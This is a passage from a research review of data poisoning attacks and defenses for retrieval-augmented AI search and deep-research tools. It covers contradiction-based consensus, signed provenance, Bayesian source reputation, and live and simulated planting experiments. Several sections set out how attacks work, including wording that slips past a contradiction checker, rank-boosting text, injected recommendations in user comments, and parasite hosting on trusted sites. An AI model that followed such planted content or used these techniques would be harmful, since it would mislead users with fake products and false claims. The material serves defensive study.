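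Even this result depends on accurate labels. The planted documents all carried the label "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so the system already had the information it needed to give them less weight. When the researchers gave planted documents better labels, the weights suppressed them less. If the forum post could pass as peer-reviewed, it would score 0.86 and win again. *ReliableRAG* (2026) has the same limitation in one test, which gives every Wikipedia passage a credibility score of 10 and every planted passage a score of 1, though it presents this as an upper bound on performance.

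Labels are less of a problem if the system computes credibility itself. *RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) describes such a system for security analysts. The system shortlists documents by similarity, then reranks them by how much support each has from other credible documents and how often analysts have confirmed its source. In a collection of 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, the median share of poisoned documents among the five retrieved fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. However, the system got fewer questions right than an undefended one, with or without poison, because it often declined to answer, which the test counted as an error. Ceraku simulated the analysts' feedback and left testing against adaptive attackers for future work.

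### Choosing a consistent, high-ranked set

Shen and colleagues' defense, ReliabilityRAG, uses the search engine's ranking as its measure of reputation, so it doesn't need source labels. It combines that ranking with a check for contradictions among the retrieved passages.

1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately. It answers "no" from passages 1 and 2, "yes" from 3 and 4, and "I don't know" from 5, which the system drops.
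2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. It finds that each "no" contradicts each "yes".
3. The system looks for the largest set of passages without a contradiction. Here, {1, 2} and {3, 4} tie.
4. It breaks the tie in favour of the higher-ranked passages, so the language model writes the final answer from 1 and 2.

If the answer from passage 5 had also been "yes", the set {3, 4, 5} would have been chosen even though the two best-ranked passages contradicted it, because this version uses rank only to break ties.

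Step 3 examines every possible subset of the passages. Twenty passages have about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds, but each extra passage doubles the number. For larger sets, the system draws small random groups of passages, gets an answer from each group, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn, so rank matters much more here than it does as a tie-breaker. In the experiments, the system drew 20 groups of two from 50 passages, and each passage had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The first passage therefore had about 10% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.06%.

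If planted passages have a combined weight of η, the probability that a group of *m* passages contains none of them is (1 − η)ᵐ. With η = 0.1 and groups of two, that is 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that there is then at least a 97.86% probability that at least half of the 20 groups contain no planted passages.

### What the guarantee requires

Shen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the chance of a planted passage getting into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of relevant passages grows. At most a fifth of those passages can be planted. The contradiction checker must also be accurate enough. If there are *m* honest passages, its error rates must satisfy

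ε₁ < μ/*m* and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1)/((1 + δ)*em*).

Here ε₁ is the chance of finding a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is the chance of missing one between an honest answer and a planted one. μ is a constant below ½, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and *e* is about 2.718. With 20 relevant passages, four of them planted, and μ set at ¼, the checker must keep false contradictions below 1.6% of honest pairs, but it can miss up to about a quarter of the real ones.

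The limit on ε₁ gets stricter as *m* grows, but a checker doesn't become more accurate because it has more passages to compare, so the result for large sets is hard to use. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, but if the weedkiller company publishes the same carefully worded claim on four sites, wording that fools the checker on one site will probably fool it on the others.

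The method can still work when the theorem's conditions fail. In simulations with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, planted passages rarely got into the chosen set until they made up about three of 10 passages, or seven of 20. With a perfect checker, the method selects exactly the honest passages as long as they are in the majority.

The limit of one fifth applies only to relevant passages. For RealtimeQA's news questions, 26% of the retrieved passages contained the true answer. One planted passage among ten could therefore make up more than a fifth of the relevant ones.

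The method also works only if the honest passages agree. That is a reasonable requirement for a question about a chemical's effect on dogs, but honest gardeners disagree about which weedkiller is best. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that, on such questions, the method would favor the view supported by the highest-ranked passages.

### How well did it work?

The table shows the share of RealtimeQA questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly from ten passages, with at most one false passage planted among them. RobustRAG is the keyword-based voting defense.

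| Defense | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG had a larger advantage when the task was to write a biography. Without an attack, it scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61, probably because ReliabilityRAG gives the model whole passages to write from instead of keywords. With a small model, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 seconds with no defense.

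How well the sampling version of ReliabilityRAG resists an attack depends heavily on where the planted passage ranks. With 50 passages and a small Mistral model, an instruction embedded in the planted passage succeeded about 22% of the time when the passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked fiftieth. When the passage ranked first, the attack succeeded more often against ReliabilityRAG than against RobustRAG, which ignores rank.

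Shen and colleagues also tried an attack meant to get past the contradiction check. If the right answer was A and the attacker wanted B, the planted passage instructed the model to answer "A or B", which the checker rarely treats as contradicting "A". When the planted passage ranked first, it got into the final set for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often answered "A" alone. But that test scored answers as right or wrong, and the weedkiller company would benefit even if an answer recommended its product alongside another.

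The method fails when planted passages form the consistent majority. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, re-implemented the contradiction check and planted five passages per question in a system that retrieved ten. Across four collections, the check missed 79% to 100% of the planted passages and discarded 19% to 53% of the honest ones. Five in ten is far beyond the theorem's limit of one fifth, so these results don't contradict it, but PoisonedRAG also planted five texts per question. *BiRD* (2026) makes the same criticism of consensus-based defenses in general.

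### Is a high rank hard to gain?

ReliabilityRAG's use of rank depends on Shen and colleagues' assumption that attackers find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom.

A high search rank is decent evidence in a source's favor when the question is popular and the search engine is well defended, but weak evidence in a data void, where few pages address the query. Bought links did little in Google but could lift a site to first place in Bing, and spider pools worked well for unusual phrases.

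Another problem with the experiments is that Shen and colleagues collected passages through Google but then re-sorted them with a reranker, because Google's snippets often cut off the useful part. Rerankers score the text, which an attacker controls, so the final order no longer reflected only Google's judgment of the site. *Led to Mislead* (2026) presents CRAFT, an attack that raises a document's position in rankers of this kind by adding fluent text. The resulting text had almost the same grammar and perplexity scores as ordinary documents. A system that uses rank as evidence of reputation should therefore keep the search engine's original order.

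Attackers may not need a famous site to get AI tools to cite their content. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) found that official party websites supplied only about 25% to 45% of the citations in AI answers about US politics. The tools often cited sites where publishing is easy, although their answers tended to reflect those sites' content poorly. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites an estimate that around 30% of citations in answers to political questions lead to user-generated content. Only tests on live tools can show how often attackers can change answers this way.

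### What a signed record proves

Provenance attestation replaces an estimate of where a document came from with a signed record of its origin and custody. In RAGShield, the system for government agencies that Patil describes, the record contains:

- a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the document's exact text
- the name of the source and its trust level
- the time of signing and the identity of the signing key
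- a digital signature covering the hash, the source's name and the time.

To check a document, the system first removes invisible characters and hidden text, and blocks the document if they made up more than 20% of it. It then recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even a single digit or signed with the wrong key.

Trust levels run from 1.0 for laws and regulations, through 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments, down to 0.1 for unsigned material. The system multiplies similarity by the trust level raised to a power α, so a larger α favours trusted sources more strongly. This is also source weighting, but an outsider can't raise a document's weight by entering a better label. For legal and medical questions, the system accepts only sources at 0.8 or above. Each chunk of a document keeps the document's label, and a set of chunks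 takes the label of its least trusted member.

Patil gives a bound for attackers who can't forge signatures. If a fraction *p* of the collection has valid signatures, then

attack success ≤ (1 − *p*) × attack success without the defense.

When every document is signed (*p* = 1), outsiders can't succeed. The bound is less convincing for lower values of *p*, because it assumes that success falls in proportion to the share of unsigned documents. If 99.9% of a collection of 8.8 million texts were signed, the 8,800 unsigned texts would be enough to attack 1,760 questions with five texts each.

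A valid signature proves that someone with the source's key approved these exact words at a certain time, but not that the words are true. The weedkiller company could validly sign its own fake reviews. An agency can also sign a document that contains a mistake or later goes out of date.

Insiders with valid keys can pass the signature check, so Patil also uses content checks to catch them. RAGShield compares each new document with authoritative ones on the same subject. In tests, this caught changes as small as a tax deduction altered from $15,000 to $15,500. However, it flags any document that is similar but not nearly identical to an official one, which would include plenty of legitimate new guidance. It also depends on the existing collection being clean. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the existing documents were already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% were.

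Patil notes that most government documents don't yet have signatures, and web pages have even less signing infrastructure. Where signatures do exist, they could also let an AI system use accurate copies from disreputable sites. If such a site reproduced the regulator's safety label exactly, the copy's hash would match that of the regulator's signed original, so the system could use the text and link to the regulator.

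### Domain names that claim to be safe

Without a signed record, a developer might ask a language model whether a domain name looks suspicious. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) tested what happens when an attacker puts a claim of safety in the name. They misspelled 64 brand names to make domains like exampel-developer-test-not-phishing.com, and compared each with a control of the same length and number of hyphens, such as exampel-developer-test-not-archived.com. Five models made 622,080 judgments in all.

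In one setting, Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90.2% of the controls but only 44.8% of the domain names that included a denial of danger, even though the prompt gave the brand's official domain for comparison. The effect depended heavily on the wording, with "not-impersonating" reducing alerts by 92 percentage points and "not-phishing" by 16.

Claims of approval could backfire. When the prompt left out the brand and its official domain, words such as "official" and "verified" raised the same model's alert rate from 32% to 98%. Some models hardly reacted to claims of safety. When the prompt included the official domain for comparison, Gemma 3 27B's alert rate never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

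Chiba and colleagues also tried splitting each name into labelled parts. In the setting above, this reduced Llama's drop from 45.3 to 19.8 points but increased a smaller Gemma model's drop from 23.8 to 51.9. Developers would have to test any such fix on the specific model and prompt they use.

The models were given only the domain names, without pages, registration records or reputation data, so the results don't measure how often a complete security system would be fooled. They show that asking a model about a domain name isn't really a reputation check, because the attacker wrote both the name and the page. The registration date and links from other sites are better evidence because the attacker can't simply type them in.

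### Combining both kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a source's reputation with a detector's verdict. Let π be the share of poisoned pages in a class of sources, *d* the share of poisoned pages that the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest pages that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged page is poisoned is

P(poisoned | flagged) = π*d*/(π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

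The following numbers are invented. Suppose a detector flags 80% of poisoned pages and 5% of unpoisoned ones. Suppose also that 20% of the pages on this subject from cheap, recently registered sites are poisoned, compared with 1% of those from established publications.

| Class of source | Poisoned before the check | Poisoned if flagged | Poisoned if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap new sites | 20% | 80% | 5% |
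| Established publications | 1% | 14% | 0.2% |

The detector's warnings are usually right about the new sites but usually wrong about the established publications, because poisoned pages are much more common on the new sites. Out of 1,000 pages on the new sites, it flags 160 of the 200 poisoned pages and 40 of the other 800, so 160 of the 200 flagged pages are poisoned. Out of 1,000 pages in the established publications, it flags eight of the ten poisoned pages and about 50 of the other 990, so only eight of about 58 flagged pages are poisoned.

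Whether to drop a flagged page also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule in which, if letting in a poisoned page is ρ times as harmful as dropping an honest one, the system should drop any page whose probability of being poisoned is at least 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ at 5, the cut-off is about 17%, so the system drops flagged pages from new sites but keeps flagged pages from established publications. With ρ at 20, perhaps for a question about poisoning, the cut-off is 4.8%, and the system drops every page from the new sites, flagged or not, as a blocklist would.

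### What a trusted host is worth to an attacker

Suppose the weedkiller company moves its fake review from a new site to an established newspaper's sponsored section without changing a word. The detector still flags it, but the estimated probability that it is poisoned falls from 80% to 14%. That is below a cut-off of 17%, so the system now accepts it.

Moving a page to a reputable domain cuts the estimated odds that it is poisoned from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of about 25. A detector flag multiplies those odds by only *d*/*f* = 16, so it doesn't fully offset the move. Parasite hosting can therefore be worth more to an attacker than rewriting the text.

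The advantage shrinks if enough attackers do the same and the defender notices. If 5% of the pages in the trusted class were poisoned, a flagged page would have a 46% chance of being poisoned, and the system would drop it. But the defender learns the new percentage only by finding planted pages, and until then the system uses the old, lower one and keeps planted pages even when they are flagged. Smaller classes would help, because a newspaper's articles, sponsored pages and reader comments have different authors and shouldn't share one estimate of how many pages are poisoned.

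### Why the two signals aren't independent

The table uses the same detection and false-alarm rates for both classes. This assumes that, among poisoned pages and among clean pages, the chance that the detector flags a page does not depend on its source. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly make this assumption in their method, but it is probably false on the web.

An attacker who works to get onto a respected site will probably also write the text more carefully. If the detector caught only 30% of poisoned pages on established sites, a flagged page there would have a 6% chance of being poisoned instead of 14%. The chance that an unflagged page there was poisoned would rise from 0.2% to 0.7%.

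Small changes in the text can have effects that large. Kumar and Sahaym tested RAGuard, a published content filter, on PoisonedRAG's planted passages, each of which begins with the target question. RAGuard caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 6.5% of honest passages, rates close to those of the invented detector above. When the researchers deleted the question from the start of each planted passage, RAGuard caught only 24%, although the system still retrieved 93% of them. A flag then multiplied the odds that a passage was poisoned by about 4 instead of 12. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defenses don't report the false-positive rate at the setting the defense would use, so a developer couldn't do this calculation from those evaluations.

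A language model that checks content may also take the source into account without being told to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that a news outlet's identity can override the article's content for models that read pages as images. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that source preferences also change with the context.

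If a model like this checks a page with the newspaper's name at the top, its verdict already partly reflects the newspaper's reputation. Applying Bayes' rule with a low π for newspapers would then count that reputation twice in the planted review's favor. One remedy is to remove the source's name before the content check, as Kumar and Sahaym did with their detector.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Without that training, a company that can't get its claim into a newspaper could outweigh the newspaper by publishing the claim on many less credible sites.

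A defender could measure the detector's error rates separately for each class of source instead of assuming that they don't depend on the source. The defender can't get these rates from Kumar and Sahaym's experiment, because the source labels they assigned identified the planted pages perfectly. Measuring the rates on real pages would take a lot of work. If 1% of pages in the trusted class are poisoned, someone would have to examine 1,000 pages to find about ten. If the detector caught eight of those ten, its true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

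## What happens when pages are planted for live AI search tools?

Most of the experiments so far put planted text straight into a collection or a list of search results. On the live web, a search engine first has to find and index the page, and the page then has to rank for whatever searches the AI tool runs. Guerra and colleagues tested this whole process by publishing pages and asking three commercial tools about them. Tang and colleagues studied a network that already publishes such pages for paying clients. Other studies from 2026 kept their planted text off the web, which avoids misleading anyone but doesn't test how hard it is to get a page to rank.

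### One page for each of 56 invented topics

Guerra and colleagues wanted data voids, so they invented topics nobody had written about. They drafted 90 and kept 56, discarding any that might do harm or that already had plenty of coverage. Some attached a false claim to a real event, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Others coined a term ("algorithmic sanctuary zones"), gave an obsolete term a new meaning, or renamed a familiar idea (two-factor authentication became "dual proof login shielding"). The rest were conspiracy theories, such as the claim that governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside.

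The team had GPT-5.2 write one page of 700 to 1,000 words on each topic. Each page included made-up names and phrases so that the researchers could detect its influence even if an answer didn't link to it. Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. This produced 504 responses (56 topics × 3 tools × 3 tones).

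The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page, five used its content without a link, and seven only linked to it.

All the questions contained the invented term or claim, because the researchers assumed that someone had already told the user about it. In the weedkiller example, the user would be asking about a new product name they had seen on a gardening forum. The experiment doesn't show how often a planted page would succeed if someone simply asked for the best weedkiller, which would bring up many competing pages.

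### Did the age of the site matter?

The researchers put 20 of the pages on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. They put the other 36 on new sites on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. They submitted 21 of those 36 pages to Google for indexing and left the other 15 for search engines to find.

| Tool | Established domain | New site, submitted | New site, not submitted |
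|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 |
| All three | 101 of 180 (56%) | 55 of 189 (29%) | 0 of 135 |

The most likely explanation for the zeros is that search engines hadn't found those pages. The sites in the last two columns were equally new and used the same host, but the team had asked Google to index them. Submitting a page is free, and once the team had submitted a new site, its page appeared in 29% of responses.

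The established domain did better overall, but the experiment can't show why because, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge, that domain differed from the new sites in age, links, hosting and indexing all at once. The new sites also weren't fresh domains in the usual sense. GitHub Pages normally gives each site a host name under github.io, so a defender who scored whole domains would have scored github.io itself, which is large and familiar.

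Each topic also had only one kind of hosting, so some of the difference could come from the topics. On the established domain, a page about green jackets at an AI summit appeared in all nine responses, while one about the return of infrared file transfer appeared in none. Hosting still had a strong effect in the study's statistical model, which accounted for each topic's type and subject. But the 180 responses covered only 20 pages, which makes them much weaker evidence than if each had been about a different page.

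The advantage of the established domain also varied by tool. It was very large in Gemini and moderate in Sonar Pro, but ChatGPT used pages from the new, submitted sites slightly more often. Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the tools overall, but the totals combine these opposite patterns. They couldn't determine which search engine ChatGPT relies on. A defender therefore can't assume that a tool's search system already favours established sites.

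### Optimization, tone and warnings

Companies that sell generative engine optimization (GEO) advise clients on how to write pages that AI tools will cite. In a preliminary test on ordinary web pages, Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve pages with features such as statistics and correct technical terms. They then included five such features in 46 of their planted pages and left them out of the other ten. The features had no detectable effect, and the data rule out a doubling or halving of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect. An attacker may have little need for polished writing when a page faces so little competition.

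The type of topic mattered more. False claims attached to recent events had about 3.6 times the average odds of success, and conspiracy theories had about 0.3 times. The tools may treat questions about conspiracies more cautiously, but the experiment didn't test why the odds differed.

Users could do little to protect themselves by rephrasing their questions. Planted pages appeared in 28% of responses to skeptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, but these differences could be due to chance. When the team added more of a planted page's vocabulary to the neutral questions, the rate in ChatGPT rose from 29% to 39%.

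Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8%) expressed any doubt about it, such as by noting that no other source confirmed the claim. Responses did so 41% of the time when the question was skeptical and 16% of the time when it was neutral. The 31% success rate includes responses that expressed doubt, so it overstates how often the tools presented a false claim as reliable.

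### A network that publishes for paying clients

The weedkiller company would probably prefer to appear when people ask which weedkiller is best. The network that Tang and colleagues studied sells this kind of exposure in China. Many of its articles contain a buyer's question, such as which liver tablets work best, followed by a ranked list with the client in first place.

To find the network, the team paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. Starting from the accounts that published these, they searched for other clients' names until searches turned up few new accounts. They identified 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and two publishing platforms, Baijiahao and 360kuai. The 466,357 articles they classified as paid placements come from 1,985 of these accounts.

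These numbers are estimates because the team can confirm payment only for the two articles it bought. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and the team classified the rest by their wording or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

The account identification method's 92% precision is also less reassuring than it sounds. Of the 72 accounts in the test sample, 65 belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have been right 90% of the time. The method wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, but seven is too small a sample to estimate how often it makes this mistake. On the other hand, the team estimates that it reached only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that such searches could find.

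### How much of the network reached AI answers?

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants to recommend products or services in nine categories that the network's clients compete in. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. The team used three methods to count how many of these pages came from the network.

| What counts as a network page | Share of cited pages |
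|---|---|
| An account in the network wrote it | 4.5% |
| As above, or it matches a network article's title or names a network account as its author | 7.2% |
| As above, or it mentions the client at all | 20% |

The 20% includes honest coverage of the clients, so it is an upper limit. The first two figures are probably too low because they leave out accounts and copies the team never found. But they also include a few genuine news reports, and removing those lowers the figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.

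The shares varied widely by assistant. They were 18%, 22% and 38% for Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, and 0%, 0% and 16% for ChatGPT. The team traced none of ChatGPT's cited pages to a network account or a copy of its work.

### Why both kinds of defense miss it

Judging the network's articles by their host would also penalise ordinary writers who publish there, as with parasite hosting in web search. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu itself runs, and blocking the platform would remove all of those citations. Blocking it would also do little to protect most of the other assistants, which mainly reached the network's articles through copies on news portals and other sites.

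Content checks struggle because each article looks ordinary and the network has changed what it writes. In March 2026, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television showed a service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days, with ranked lists as its example. Between December 2025 and September 2026, ranked lists fell from 50% to 18% of the titles on the network's main Bilibili accounts, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. A filter for ranked lists would have caught far fewer articles by September 2026.

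The articles about one client, a bicycle brand, changed much more abruptly. From March to August, 87 of the 118 were still rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 took other forms. Most were supposed corrections, which said that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. Regulators issued a bulletin about this kind of marketing at about the same time. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients had started asking for something different.

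Checking an answer against its sources doesn't help here either. Wenxin twice repeated the network's claim that the bicycle brand is the "king" of its market, and the pages it cited contained that claim.

### Which coordination signals remain?

The network's accounts kept working together as the articles changed. Tang and colleagues tested whether their timing could be coincidence by comparing it with the timing expected if each account posted at a similar rate on random dates.

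| Signal | In the network | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an account's active weeks in which another account promoted the same client (Bilibili) | 61.5% | 29.4% |
| Time until another account promoted the same client (Bilibili) | 24 hours | 90 hours |
| Time between copies of a title by paired accounts on different platforms | 32 minutes | 282 days |

These figures are medians. The first comparison could be circular, because the team had used same-day posting as one way to identify the accounts. When the team excluded accounts identified only that way, 101 of 174 clients still had more overlap than chance would explain.

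The accounts also had unusually few followers. The median on Bilibili was nine, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets in the same searches. An account with so few followers has little reason to post dozens of buying guides unless it expects software to read them.

Honest publishers can show some of the same signs. Local newspapers often run the same agency story within minutes of each other, and car magazines reprint manufacturers' press releases. The rule for identifying accounts initially matched 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content. Coordination is therefore better evidence that articles share an origin than that they are false.

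That is still useful to an AI system. Voting defenses such as RobustRAG give each passage one vote, so the bicycle brand's articles, which came from 188 accounts, would each count separately. Tang and colleagues recommend treating pages from one coordinated group as a single source, for instance by merging near-identical titles before the model writes its answer. An AI company can do that with the pages it retrieves, but the platforms can find the groups much more easily because they can see every account's full history.

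A network could hide these signals by using each account for fewer clients and spacing out its posts, but it would then need more accounts to publish the same number of articles.

### Did the articles change the answers?

Tang and colleagues asked eight assistants about 14 other clients that the network had promoted for months. The assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. The study doesn't show that the network's articles led to these mentions of its clients, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the articles. Some of the clients also attract genuine coverage that could explain why they appeared.

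In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it, and 15% of the time when they didn't. The pages may have influenced the answers, but the same gap could arise if better-known clients appear more often in both pages and answers.

Clients with more articles weren't named more often, which also counts against a simple effect. The results depended mostly on the category. In five categories, the assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers, and in four they named it in no more than 17%. Advertising may work in some markets and not others, or the clients in the first five categories may be better known.

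The assistants often found reliable information where it existed. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice company that regulators had penalised, but 19 of 25 answers about that company mentioned the penalty.

Researchers would have to promote randomly chosen products, or ones that don't exist, to measure the effect properly. The television programme promoted something that didn't exist, and Guerra and colleagues did much the same with invented topics. Those tests show that planted pages can cause a false answer, while the network study shows how widely companies pay to have such pages planted.

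### What can one comment do to a research report?

A deep-research agent runs many searches on a question and writes a long report with citations. A single page can still matter because, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* reports, the searches often return the same few pages, many of them open to comments or edits from anyone. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, and 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved were user-generated. In one system, the same YouTube video came up for 11 differently worded questions.

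The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each topic, they chose the user-generated page that came up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, they added a recommendation of about 13 words for an invented product or business to the snippet that the system received.

| System | Runs in which the planted text arrived | Reports naming the fake when it arrived | Reports naming the fake overall |
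|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The study's abstract reports the range in the third column, 38% to 51%. The last column better reflects how often a user would encounter the fake, because it includes runs in which the chosen page never appeared.

Real attacks would probably succeed less often than the simulated ones, which put the planted words in the snippet every time. A search engine might choose another part of the page, and moderators might delete the comment. When the researchers instead added longer text to the end of whole Reddit threads and targeted three pages per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports named the fake.

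After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said people were already trying to plant recommendations there. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The study also tested both kinds of defense. Perplexity detectors failed because the planted text was more fluent than real comments, so a filter for odd text would have removed the honest ones instead. Blocking eight platforms for user-generated content kept the planted text out. The researchers warn that this makes reports worse, although the average quality rating fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the rating mainly reflects how well the model writes and wouldn't reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. If they are right, the study didn't measure how much blocking those platforms harms the reports.

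The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial systems without publishing false information, so they only examined which sources those systems cite. User-generated pages supplied 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. The risk may therefore differ greatly between products that do the same job.

### Does one page suffice, or does it take several?

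Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested product recommendations by saving real search results for 225 products and replacing the main brand on some of the pages with an invented one, so the invented brand got a real page's praise and its position in the results. When they altered the top three pages, the 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases.

They also altered one page at a time, testing six models with publicly available weights on digital products only. When the altered page was the top result, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake product 27% of the time. When it was lower in the results, the six models recommended the fake product only 1% to 4% of the time. The title is therefore accurate for some models, but only if the altered page ranks first. More than half of the top results in the study were user-generated pages, so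 the first position isn't necessarily well protected.

Planted pages fooled the models most often about restaurants (82% of cases) and least often about phones and computers (23%). The pages succeeded less often in categories where the models named the same real brands before receiving any search results. This fits the earlier finding that a model's memory protects it on familiar questions but not on obscure ones.

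In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 models endorsed an invented product or service. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced either the top search result or the top three with made-up pages. Endorsement rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Instructions or claims hidden in a page's code rarely worked. A single page that posed as an institution succeeded 14% of the time on average. The success rate was 25% for three different sources that agreed, and 37% when the three also cited one another.

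Chen and colleagues then varied the number of agreeing sources for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference. The model seems to have treated apparently separate sources as independent evidence, so a network that publishes through hundreds of accounts could be more effective than one that reposts everything under a single name.

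The safest model differed between the two studies. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in Luo and Chen's test and the most vulnerable in Chen and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the fake in Chen and colleagues' test but did so in about half of the cases in Luo and Chen's. Differences in test design may explain these results. Chen and colleagues used whole invented pages, and Claude often noticed that they looked coordinated. Luo and Chen changed only the brand name on real pages, mostly in Chinese, which left much less to notice. A developer who relied on only one of these tests could choose a vulnerable model.

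The tests of defenses also conflict. When Chen and colleagues told three models to scrutinise their sources, the attack success rate fell for all three, in one case from 17% to 6%. But it rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points when Luo and Chen told their models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands. They suggest that the warning drew the models' attention to a fake brand they would otherwise have ignored.

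Luo and Chen also tried a simple form of source reputation. They ranked editorial sites first, shops next and user-generated pages last, without changing the text. This reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 42% across six models, preventing about one fake recommendation in six. The altered pages were still among the ten that the model read, so the test only measures the effect of moving them down a short list. Demoting a page so far that the model never receives it could have a larger effect.

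Stricter models can also reject legitimate sources. In a small side test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Without any planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every attack in the main test, denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on existed. With planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases and gave the command to install it.

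### Fake shops in ordinary answers

Researchers planted the text in most of these tests, but a shopping test from November 2026 looked for harmful sites that were already on the web. The company Podqi ran the test and The Verge reported the results, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were.

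Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. They included shops that impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

The problem was worst for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. Both probably have less reliable coverage, so these results are consistent with the data-void experiment. But Landymore doesn't report whether the fake shops tried to influence AI tools. They may have targeted ordinary search results, and the chatbots may have found them there.

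Domain reputation should also work well against fake shops. A fake shop can copy its text word for word from the real one, so a content check would find little wrong, but its web address, registration date and owner all differ from the brand's.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

AI companies replace their models so quickly that most of these results describe older ones.

| Study | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
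|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | GPT-4o mini in the simulated attacks |
| Luo and Chen | Six, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven in the main test, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

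By December 2026, newer generations from all three companies had superseded every model in the table. Perplexity's Sonar Pro has no version number, and Landymore gives no version numbers for the chatbots in the shopping test. Tang and colleagues used the Chinese assistants through their public websites in October 2026, so those results are among the most recent. Their ChatGPT results are much less current because they come from the two oldest OpenAI models in the table, not from the ChatGPT app.

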